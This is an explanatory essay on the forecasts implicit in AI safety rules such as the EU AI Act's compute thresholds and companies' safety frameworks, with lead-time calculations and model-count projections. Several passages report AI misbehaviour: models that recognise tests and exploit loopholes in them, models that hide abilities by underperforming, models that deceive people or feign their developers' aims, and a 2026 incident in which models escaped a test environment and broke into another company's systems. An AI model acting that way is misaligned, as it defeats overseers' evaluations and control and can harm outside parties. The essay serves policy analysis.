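# The capability forecasts implicit in AI safety policies and regulations

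## What safety rules assume about future AI

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models (models that can handle a wide range of tasks, from writing to programming). The law bases the threshold for these duties on the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or ten million billion billion, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

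By default, developers of smaller models have none of these extra duties. This exemption serves its purpose only if smaller models are not dangerous enough to need the duties and remain so as the technology changes. That assumption is an embedded forecast, meaning a claim about future AI that must be true for a rule to achieve its stated purpose, whether or not the rule's drafters stated the claim.

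The forecast in the AI Act is somewhat weaker than the 10^25 threshold alone suggests. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that its model above the threshold does not belong in that category. The law can therefore tolerate some dangerous models below the threshold, provided they are rare and visible enough for officials to identify individually. *Recital 111* gives part of the drafters' reasoning. It describes training computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", calls the threshold an initial one, and says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of risk. It does not state how long the approximation would last. An analyst can try to calculate that, but the result would not show what the drafters believed.

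### Company frameworks and laws

AI developers write some of the rules themselves, in safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing severe risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. Four more joined later, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies by December 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy paired levels of capability with the safeguards each one required. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety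 Framework lists "Critical Capability Levels", each the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way.

Such a policy works through if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model meets a stated condition. The condition that brings a rule's duties into force is its trigger. Nine of the twelve policies use capability thresholds, which are triggers defined by what a model can do. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, one of its thresholds was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

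Governments and legislatures write the other family of rules, and they have relied on triggers that can be applied without testing a model. The best known is the compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a negotiating draft of the AI Act, defined a FLOP as any mathematical operation or assignment on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store numbers that are not whole. A FLOP threshold counts total operations, not operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single A100, an Nvidia AI chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, about a thousand such chips would take a year to reach 10^25.

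Other laws and orders also use compute thresholds like the AI Act's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to notify the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, combines the two families. It uses a compute threshold, also 10^26, to identify "frontier" models, and requires their large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and define their own capability thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, puts similar duties on large developers of frontier models.

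Some rules are also triggered by dates. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them, including with fines, from 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### Five kinds of embedded forecast

A forecast of *level* predicts what capability corresponds to a measured quantity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A threshold a thousand times lower than the general one is reasonable only if biological models become dangerous with far less computation than general models. Level forecasts can also fail because the measurement omits something that affects capability. Many models now work through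 a problem at length before they answer, and *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the European and American thresholds both ignore the computation this takes. If developers can substitute it for training, a given amount of training computation will correspond to more capability than it used to.

Most frameworks rank dangers by level, which implies a forecast of the order in which they will appear. Anthropic had one threshold for models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds, and a higher one for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. A model that was useful to state scientists but of little use to amateurs would reach the higher threshold first. Microsoft's framework uses a different order. Its "medium" level covers some assistance to an expert with a known weapon, and help for people with little skill comes only at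 "critical". The two companies are grading different kinds of help, so both could be right, but they have prepared for different sequences.

*Pace* concerns how fast models change between checks. A company that tests its models every six months assumes that six months is too short for a model to go from plainly harmless to dangerous. Whether that is true depends partly on how progress is measured. Heim and Koessler estimate that training computation grows about fourfold a year. Effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, grows faster. If a new method gets the same result from half the operations, each operation counts double. Another measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter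 standard of success, and reports that the coding tasks AI agents could complete reliably went from under ten minutes of a programmer's time to about half an hour in about a year.

Forecasts of *detectability* concern whether tests will show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the evidence that they will has weakened. Safety rules tied to a threshold don't help if nobody notices the crossing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Compute thresholds avoid this problem because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, but they have a smaller problem with verification. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that regulators depend on the figures developers report and have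 no independent technical means of checking them.

The remaining kind of forecast concerns *response*, or whether safeguards and institutions will be ready when a model meets the trigger. OpenAI's promise to hold back a "High" model until it has sufficient safeguards works smoothly only if those safeguards exist by the time the model does. Eight of the twelve company policies set conditions for halting development, which is a fallback if safeguards are not ready, but it assumes that the company will in fact stop. Governments also depend on others being ready to act. Executive Order 14110 relied in part on cloud providers to spot and report large training runs, and Clark observed in 2024 that governments would need to hire people able to interpret the results of tests on models above the thresholds.

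One rule usually depends on several of these forecasts at once. Ansari lists three assumptions behind the 10^25 threshold and considers all of them problematic: that someone can reliably measure or report training computation, that the threshold separates higher-risk from lower-risk models, and that it will remain useful as the field advances. In the terms above, these are forecasts of detectability, level and pace. The rule also depends on a forecast of response, because notifying the Commission achieves little unless the Commission has the staff to act on the notification.

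### What else goes into a threshold

Some numbers in AI rules are political compromises rather than their drafters' best guesses about AI. EU negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations before settling on 10^25, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the deal they reached in December 2023. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had already offered 10^26 in *Frontier AI Regulation* as an example of a threshold above which a model might have dangerous capabilities, while conceding that no rigorous method existed for telling this in advance. Because the negotiators were bargaining over a 100,000-fold range, the figure they chose is weak evidence of what any of them expected.

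Other numbers reflect value judgements about who should bear a burden or which mistake is worse. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to companies above a certain revenue. When the threshold was $100 million a year, a California Assembly committee analysis said it was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised it to $500 million (California Assembly, 2025). This is a judgement about fairness to small firms, and no fact about AI could show it to be mistaken. More generally, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks locking in measures that do not work and waiting for proof leaves society exposed. Two regulators who agree on every forecast could still set different thresholds because one is more concerned about locking in ineffective measures.

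Developers can also adopt safeguards as a precaution, without predicting that a model is dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*). The possible harm was very large and the companies could not show that their models were safe, which was reason enough to add the safeguards. If the models later turn out to have been harmless, that will not show the decision was wrong, as it would for a prediction that they were dangerous.

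These distinctions matter much more for judging the people who wrote a rule than for judging whether the rule will work, because a threshold works only if certain things are true, however it was chosen. The revenue test in SB 53, for example, was meant to spare start-ups, and nobody needed a theory of AI progress to propose it. But the law will protect Californians from catastrophic risk only if companies with revenue under $500 million do not train the models that pose it. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could train such a model and still fall below the threshold.

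### Why unstated forecasts cause trouble

In March 2024, Clark estimated that training a model with 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, an amount that many companies had already spent on a single run. He concluded that under the AI Act the EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems than it anticipated". One can count the models above the threshold, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Clark may well have been right, but the law's text is not enough to settle the question, because neither Article 51 nor Recital 111 states how many models the drafters expected.

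Leaving forecasts unstated also makes safety rules harder to debate. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill, in September 2024, he objected to its level forecast. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he argued that smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous", in a letter quoted by GZERO Media. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computation used to train them, so his objection applies to it too. But less depends on the forecast in SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report information and, unlike SB 1047, does not require them to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. If either bill had stated how dangerous smaller models were expected to become, and by when, Newsom and the bill's supporters would have had a specific claim to debate.

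The difficulty matters most in practice when a rule needs updating. The December 2023 draft of the AI Act only allowed the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold, while the final text requires it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. But Article 51 doesn't specify how to decide when an update is necessary. In April 2026, Bertuzzi found that experts and EU governments had urged an update, though the Commission had not committed to one.

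Proposals differ on whether compute thresholds should rise or fall over time. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a threshold could fall by formula as algorithms improve, because the same computation buys more capability each year. American law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation in a similar way. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26, and Heim and Koessler see reasons to move thresholds in either direction. A threshold meant to mark a fixed degree of danger should fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to identify the most advanced models of the day should rise as training runs grow. The AI Act supports both readings, since it refers to systemic risk but defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

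## How to work out the forecast inside a rule

An analyst can work out the forecasts in a rule in six steps: quote the rule's purpose, list its parameters, identify which futures would defeat the purpose, find the range of each parameter in which the rule still succeeds, check the result against the drafting history, and label each forecast as stated, inferred or necessary.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) contains an example commitment that suits a first attempt, because Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it and helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks, explained his reasoning for each part. The commitment concerns models that could talk someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer of such a model may release it only in ways that reliably keep this advice from a determined user, and must store it where terrorists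 would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release the model, or even keep it.

Karnofsky's stated purpose is to "contain the risk of widely proliferating expertise in weapons of mass destruction" without imposing costly safeguards on models that pose no such risk. A commitment that caught dozens of harmless models would also have failed, so the analyst has to look both for dangerous models it would miss and for harmless ones it would catch.

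The capability threshold is only one of the parameters. In his notes, Karnofsky suggests a user with a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and a chance of success above 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. Other parameters are easier to miss, such as which tests stand in for the real task, how often the developer runs them, how long safeguards take to install, and what happens if they aren't ready.

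Each parameter suggests a way for the commitment to fail, and each failure corresponds to a forecast that must be true to prevent it.

| Future that would defeat the commitment | Forecast that rules it out | What Karnofsky wrote | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model does badly on biology and chemistry questions but can still guide an amateur | Order: models can answer the questions before they can guide anyone | Poor results could suggest that a model would be a poor substitute for an expert | Stated |
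| A model goes from a clear pass to dangerous between two tests | Pace: models change slowly enough for tests to catch them | Developers can leave a buffer and act when the capability seems near (he gives no growth rate) | Inferred |
| A model has the ability but testers fail to bring it out | Detectability: tests show what a model can do | Nobody will probably ever be able to rule the ability out completely | Necessary |
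| Users can still trick the model into helping, and the developer releases it anyway | Response: safeguards will be ready, or the developer will wait | There is no guarantee of a solution by any given time, and voluntary promises alone will not stop a race | Necessary |

A stated forecast is one the rule's authors wrote down. An inferred forecast is one that the text or its history suggests they held. A necessary forecast has to be true for the rule to work, whether or not anyone believed it. Each forecast gets the label that reflects the best evidence of what the authors believed, so a stated forecast will usually be necessary as well. In the last two rows, Karnofsky expressed doubt about things that must be true for his commitment to work, so it would be wrong to say that he predicted them.

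Authors often name a condition without predicting that it will hold. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued that its proposal would halt AI development when models became dangerous and let it continue otherwise, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" The post later warned that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

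The drafting history of a law usually includes recitals, earlier drafts and committee papers, but company policies have less of a public record. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company policies for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. If a company doesn't publish a log of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed its mind about AI or just wanted a looser rule.

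Some drafters have begun to ask for the forecast directly. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models asked developers for best-effort estimates of when risks would arrive, for example as ranges or probability distributions. A template for company frameworks that METR published in August 2025 has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". If a company fills in that section, readers don't need to infer its forecast.

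### The lead-time condition

Solving for a range is easiest when the parameters are numbers, as in rules about timing. METR wrote in 2023 that a framework should keep "protective measures ahead of whatever dangerous capabilities AI systems have". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a commitment to pause or delay new models "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. Whether safeguards can stay ahead depends on lead time, the time between the first usable warning and the arrival of the dangerous capability.

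Suppose that a model which only just passes a safety test has a buffer of B, meaning that a dangerous model would need B times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, it grows by a factor of G^L in L years, and the danger arrives when G^L equals B. Taking logarithms gives the lead time in years:

L = ln B / ln G

The worst case begins just after a test. The developer learns nothing more until the next one, and only then starts to install safeguards. If T is the interval between tests and S is the time the safeguards take, both in years, the trigger works only if:

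ln B / ln G > T + S

The fastest growth that the rule can tolerate is therefore B^(1/(T + S)).

An invented developer keeps a sixfold buffer, tests every six months and needs three months to install safeguards, so T + S is 0.75 years and 6^(1/0.75) is about 10.9. The policy works if effective compute grows less than about 11-fold a year and can fail if it grows faster. The policy therefore embeds a forecast of pace, even if nobody at the company has thought about growth rates.

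Doubling the buffer to twelvefold would raise the tolerable growth to about 27 times a year, while testing every three months with the buffer unchanged would raise it to 36 times. Poor testing would lower it. If testers bring out only as much ability as they would expect from half the effective compute, the true buffer is threefold and the policy tolerates growth of only about 4.3 times a year. That is barely more than the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler estimated for training computation, which excludes improvements in algorithms.

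This calculation assumes smooth growth, but developers train models one at a time. If our invented developer's next model used ten times the effective compute of its last, it could exceed the sixfold buffer in one step, and frequent tests of the old model would give no warning. The developer would have to test the new model during training, before it used up the buffer.

It also assumes that someone can measure B. METR (2024) noted that a good continuous measure of capability would let developers describe their safety buffers and forecast how soon they would need safeguards. Such a measure is hard to build because researchers are unsure which abilities a given harm requires, and legal and ethical limits prevent them from testing the harmful activity itself. Without one, a developer can write "sixfold" in its policy and still have little idea how close its models are to being dangerous.

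### Declaring and justifying the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already described this problem. It lists ten assumptions behind safety plans that rely on evaluations and notes that the list is incomplete.

Three assumptions concern existing models. The first is that evaluators have thought of every important way a model could cause harm. The second is that a model that fails their test tasks is also unable to do the real ones. The third is that evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities, including any it hides by deliberately doing badly.

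The other seven concern models that nobody has built yet. Developers prepare for these by looking for precursor capabilities, which are abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. This only works if:

- evaluators have foreseen the threats from the next generation of models;
- their test tasks really measure the precursors;
- a model can't become dangerous without the precursors;
- testers bring the precursors out fully;
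- the gap in compute between precursor and danger is large enough for testers to catch it;
- evaluators track everything that improves models, including data and algorithms;
- their forecasts from all this are accurate.

The fifth item is the lead-time condition without the time needed for safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can robustly justify it, because no method exists for predicting whether there will be a gap between a precursor and a dangerous ability, or how large it will be. The two might both result from some third change in the model and appear together.

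A more recent paper, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), gives some grounds for hope. It reports a warning signal based on both a model's internal workings and its behaviour. In the experiments, the capability appeared after 1.11 to 1.36 times as much training as the signal did. If a large model followed the same pattern and the signal appeared three months into training, the capability would follow between ten days and a month later. A developer could stop the training run in that time, but could not install safeguards that take three months. The paper states that it has not shown that the method works on the most advanced models.

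Barnett and Thiergart think several of the assumptions could be justified when the danger is misuse by people, since evaluators can consult experts on how criminals might work. They are much more pessimistic about models that act on their own, because such a model might find a route to harm that no human had considered and that requires none of the abilities tested.

They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the result. Developers could withhold details that would help an attacker. If a developer did not list its assumptions, or the experts found its justifications inadequate, regulation could stop it from continuing development.

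How severe this would be depends on the standard of proof. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability, and they think some assumptions can't be justified with present methods. Applied strictly, the proposal could therefore halt work on such systems immediately. People who think developers should have to prove safety first may welcome that, while others will see it as in effect a moratorium. But I don't think the case for publishing the assumptions depends on who is right. A regulator could require the list and the outside review, and decide separately what should happen when a justification is weak.

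Companies were still far from this at the end of 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had given a justification in advance for why its combination of thresholds and safeguards would keep risk within its own limits. Half of them scored 10 percent or less on that criterion.

Pistillo proposes that frameworks replace their differing capability thresholds with a standard list of precursor capabilities, which would make the assumptions about precursors even more important. An earlier trigger gives developers more time, but it doesn't help if a model can become dangerous without showing any of the listed capabilities.

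### Beliefs and risk tolerance

The people who set a strict threshold may have expected danger soon, or they may have thought danger unlikely and been very cautious. We can't tell which from the threshold alone. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the same observation fits several explanations equally well.

Regulators with very different forecasts can choose the same threshold. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards whenever they cost less than the harm they would be expected to prevent. If the safeguards cost C, the harm would be of size H, and an unprotected model would cause it with probability p, the regulator will set the threshold where p equals C/H. A regulator who thinks the harm would be 100 times the cost will set it where p is 1 percent, while one who thinks the harm would be 10,000 times the cost will set it where p is 0.01 percent. If both settle on 10^25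 operations, their rules are identical, but the first thinks a model at the threshold is a hundred times as likely to cause a catastrophe as the second does.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security and safety policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building evaluation facilities too early. A government that followed this advice would write rules that seemed to be based on a forecast of rapid progress, even if its officials thought slow progress more likely.

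If the people who wrote a rule stated their risk tolerance, an analyst could work backwards from the rule to their beliefs. But Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of it would be acceptable.

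Comparing thresholds set by the same people can help a little. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for biological models than for other models. We can infer what its drafters believed about biological models from this only if they were equally cautious about both kinds. They may have been more cautious about biology because a pandemic would be so bad.

Economists face a similar problem when they infer inflation expectations from bond prices. The US Treasury sells ordinary bonds and bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, and the difference between their yields is a common measure of the inflation that investors expect. But the difference also includes a premium for the risk that inflation will differ from expectations, and inflation-linked bonds are harder to trade, which lowers their price. In a letter for the San Francisco Fed, Martin Andreasen and Jens Christensen estimated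 that correcting for the difficulty of trading raised measured expected inflation for the year ahead by about 0.75 percentage points on average. They had 19 years of prices for many different bonds and could check their answer against surveys of forecasters, whereas someone studying a safety rule may have only one number.

Necessary forecasts don't have this problem, because they don't depend on anyone's state of mind. A sixfold buffer with nine months of delay can fail at twelvefold growth whether the developer was complacent, cautious or copying a competitor.

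### Do if-then commitments need a forecast?

Advocates of if-then commitments have often presented them as a way to avoid arguing about forecasts. Karnofsky wrote in his Carnegie article that adopting them does not require agreement on whether major risks are imminent. People who expect dangerous models soon would get safeguards soon, and people who expect them much later or never would put up with little more than some testing. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10 percent, but said he had tried to work on proposals that made sense to people who disagreed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes evaluations under such commitments as "tripwires rather than forecasts", which settle who acts and how "without needing to predict when", but it adds that the commitments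 only "partially escape" the reliance on prediction.

The lead-time condition contains no date, so a policy that satisfies it works as well for a capability that arrives in 2047 as for one that arrives in 2027, provided capabilities are growing no faster at the time. Two people who disagree by decades about when a model will be able to help build a weapon can therefore support the same commitment without contradicting themselves, which is a political advantage. They still need to agree about how quickly models will improve just before they reach the threshold.

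When safeguards are slow to build, the rule again depends on a forecast of when the capability will arrive. If our invented developer needed two years to install its safeguards, its sixfold buffer would be enough only if effective compute grew no faster than about twofold a year. With faster growth, the developer would have to start work before its tests gave any warning, so it would need some idea of the arrival date to decide when to start. Karnofsky suggests that companies plan in this way, by estimating that dangerous models are "N years" off and staffing their safety teams to be ready by then. He also warns against assuming that the commitments will be mature enough to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if these arrive within a few years.

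Commitments also need a forecast of the order in which capabilities will arrive, because the people writing them must choose in advance which capabilities to watch. Karnofsky admits that today's choices may later look irrelevant, and that a risk nobody considered may turn out to matter most. His answer is that different threats often call for the same protection. Strong security for a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it, helps against weapons, cyberattacks and probably dangers that nobody has identified yet. This answer works well for security but much less well for safeguards that block a particular kind of request, because someone has to know which requests to block.

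Detection has been harder than the word "tripwire" suggests. The commitments were supposed to settle disagreements about the danger. The inconclusive tests that led developers to add safeguards in 2025 justified precautions, but they couldn't settle those disagreements.

Once a rule's condition is met, someone has to act on it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes commitments a cautious person might have written in 2020, to pause AI development if models deceive people or pretend to share their developers' aims. It argues that models have now done these things, or nearly done them, so companies should pause. This is weak evidence about real commitments, because nobody had made these commitments and it is easy to choose conditions with hindsight. But it shows how a condition that once sounded alarming can be met gradually and stop seeming like a reason to halt.

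Governments may be no readier. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 kinds of government response, such as containing a model already in use, against a range of imagined AI crises. In most cases, they judged that a government could not use the response in time unless it had prepared beforehand. They stress that these results are preliminary because they rated only 13 of 65 responses, with at most two people rating each one.

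### When the authors believed nothing in particular

Another objection is that a rule may not contain a forecast. A committee can agree on a number without agreeing on a reason for it, as the EU's negotiators may have done with 10^25, and a company can copy a clause from a competitor.

This is a good objection to inferred forecasts and a reason to use that label sparingly. It doesn't apply to necessary forecasts, because whether they hold doesn't depend on how the number was chosen.

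The forecast inside a vague rule is harder to work out. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for giving numerical thresholds, and that most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help would count as meaningful. An analyst can't calculate when such a rule would fail, because the company can decide what it means after seeing the model. The rule then depends on a forecast that the company's managers will interpret it strictly, even when doing so might delay a valuable product.

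## What compute thresholds assume about computation and capability

There are two ways to calculate how much computation went into training a model. The first multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. The second multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model processes during training, and then by six, because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, gives the same estimate.

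Deciding which operations count is harder. The AI Act's Recital 111 includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that California's SB 53 also counts retraining. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a huge body of data, because research linking computation to performance had measured only that stage. They also found that later training usually added about 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. In 2024, therefore, the choice of which operations to count made little difference to the total.

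If a developer contests the EU's presumption of systemic risk and the Commission accepts its arguments, the extra duties end when the Commission announces its decision. If it rejects them, the Commission says the duties apply from when the model met the threshold, so contesting the presumption does not delay them. Executive Order 14110 imposed lighter duties. Developers had to report, among other things, how they protected a model's weights, but they did not need permission to continue. South Korea adopted the American figure of 10^26 for the safety duties in its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026.

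In the EU, most duties also depend on the developer placing the model on the market, because the Act's definition leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A Huxiu commentary calls this a structural gap. Its main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model can be far above the 10^25 FLOP threshold and still be in testing, so the exemption works only if models rarely do serious harm before release.

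### The three forecasts behind the number

A compute threshold relies on three forecasts. The first is that more training computation will generally produce a more capable model. The second is that, while the threshold is in force, any model dangerous enough to need oversight will take more computation to train than the threshold. The third is that the models above the threshold, or at least the companies that make them, will be few enough for officials to examine.

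Legislators rarely wrote down the assumptions behind compute thresholds, but Belfield (2024), an advocate of frontier AI regulation, did so in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He called it a "key assumption" that larger training runs would continue to give better results. He expected that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and said the 10^26 threshold was intended to rise so that it covered only a small number of systems. He also listed developments that would undermine his proposals, including a failure of scaling, large improvements in algorithms and advances in spreading a training run across many sites.

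The Commission came close to stating the third forecast in its 2024 questions and answers on the Act, where it wrote that "a handful of companies" currently developed models with systemic risk and that this may change (European Commission). That describes the market in 2024, so for the EU the forecast is best labelled as necessary rather than stated.

The first forecast can hold while the second fails. Suppose a dangerous capability takes E operations to produce today, and better algorithms make each operation A times as productive every year. After t years a developer needs only E/A^t operations, and the capability drops below a threshold of T operations once:

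t > ln(E/T) / ln A

If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, the threshold is 10^25 and efficiency triples every year, models at the threshold will reach that capability in about 2.1 years. Throughout that time, a bigger model would still beat a smaller one built with the same methods. A graph showing that capability rises with computation is therefore good evidence that bigger models will be more capable, but little evidence that models below the threshold will continue to lack the capability.

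### How far apart 10^25 and 10^26 are

The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds equals about a year and a half of growth in training computation, so it may not reflect a serious disagreement about risk. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. At fivefold growth, a tenfold increase takes ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years, or 17 months. It takes 20 months at fourfold growth and 15 at sixfold.

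Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The first model that Epoch AI places above 10^26 is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26. That is a 22-fold increase in 23 months, or fivefold a year.

So two regulators who expected danger at the same level of capability could have chosen 10^25 and 10^26 because one expected the law to take effect a year and a half later. The Commission has also raised a different threshold tenfold. Its draft guidelines suggested 10^22 operations as a sign that a model was general-purpose, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the texts by the law firm Orrick, and the final version raised the figure to 10^23.

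Growth may not continue at this pace. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run, and that is barely more than Grok-3. Had the record kept growing fivefold a year from Grok-3, it would have passed 7 × 10^27 by November 2026. It may have done so without being reported, since the leading companies now publish little about how they train their models. But there are also physical and economic reasons to expect a slowdown. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The total computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The top laboratories have increased their training computation faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. If training computation also grew only 2.5-fold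 a year, a tenfold increase would take two and a half years, and a fixed threshold would go out of date more slowly.

### How many models will be covered

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models will exceed training compute thresholds by the end of 2028, a forecast that the drafters of the AI Act left out. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and two had been trained with more than 10^26.

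They began with the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow 4.1-fold a year. They got this figure by averaging a published forecast of 3.4 with the historical rate of 6.3, giving the forecast three times the weight, which they admit is a subjective choice. They then assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the next two years. The rest would go to running models and to experiments.

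Kumar and Manning then divided the training computation among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest (Google's Gemini Ultra) accounted for 90 percent of it, and those in the next tenfold band for 8.6 percent. This pattern had been stable since 2017, so they projected it forward. They were much less sure what share the largest single run would use. If it uses half of a year's training computation, at most two developers can work at that scale, but if it uses 5 percent, as many as twenty can. They ran their forecasting model 1,000 times, varying the uncertain quantities.

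| Models covered (median, with 90% interval) | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, running total | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, running total | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 31 (23–39) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

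The running totals include old models that few people still use, so they overstate a regulator's daily work. The year-to-year differences between the medians are more informative, and imply about 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48, or nearly one a week, in 2028.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 through 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90 percent interval. This is weaker support than they suggest, because they had used data from the same years to build the model. The end of 2024 is a somewhat better test, because they left that year's data out of the fit except to set the size of its largest model. They got a count of 23, and Epoch AI had found 24.

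They caution that their totals are not counts of regulated models. Some of the models will never be sold in Europe, and some may generate only images or video and so might not count as general-purpose. The totals may also leave out regulated models, because the database covers only notable models and the forecast ignores companies that modify another company's model.

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, which ends with releases from mid-2025, contains 33 models. It also names 22 that are probably below the threshold but might exceed it. The count is consistent with the forecast of 45 by the end of 2025, but the list ends too early to test the forecast of 77 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and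 Manning's median for a date close to the start of 2027 is 24. The two studies break the problem down differently, but both depend on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

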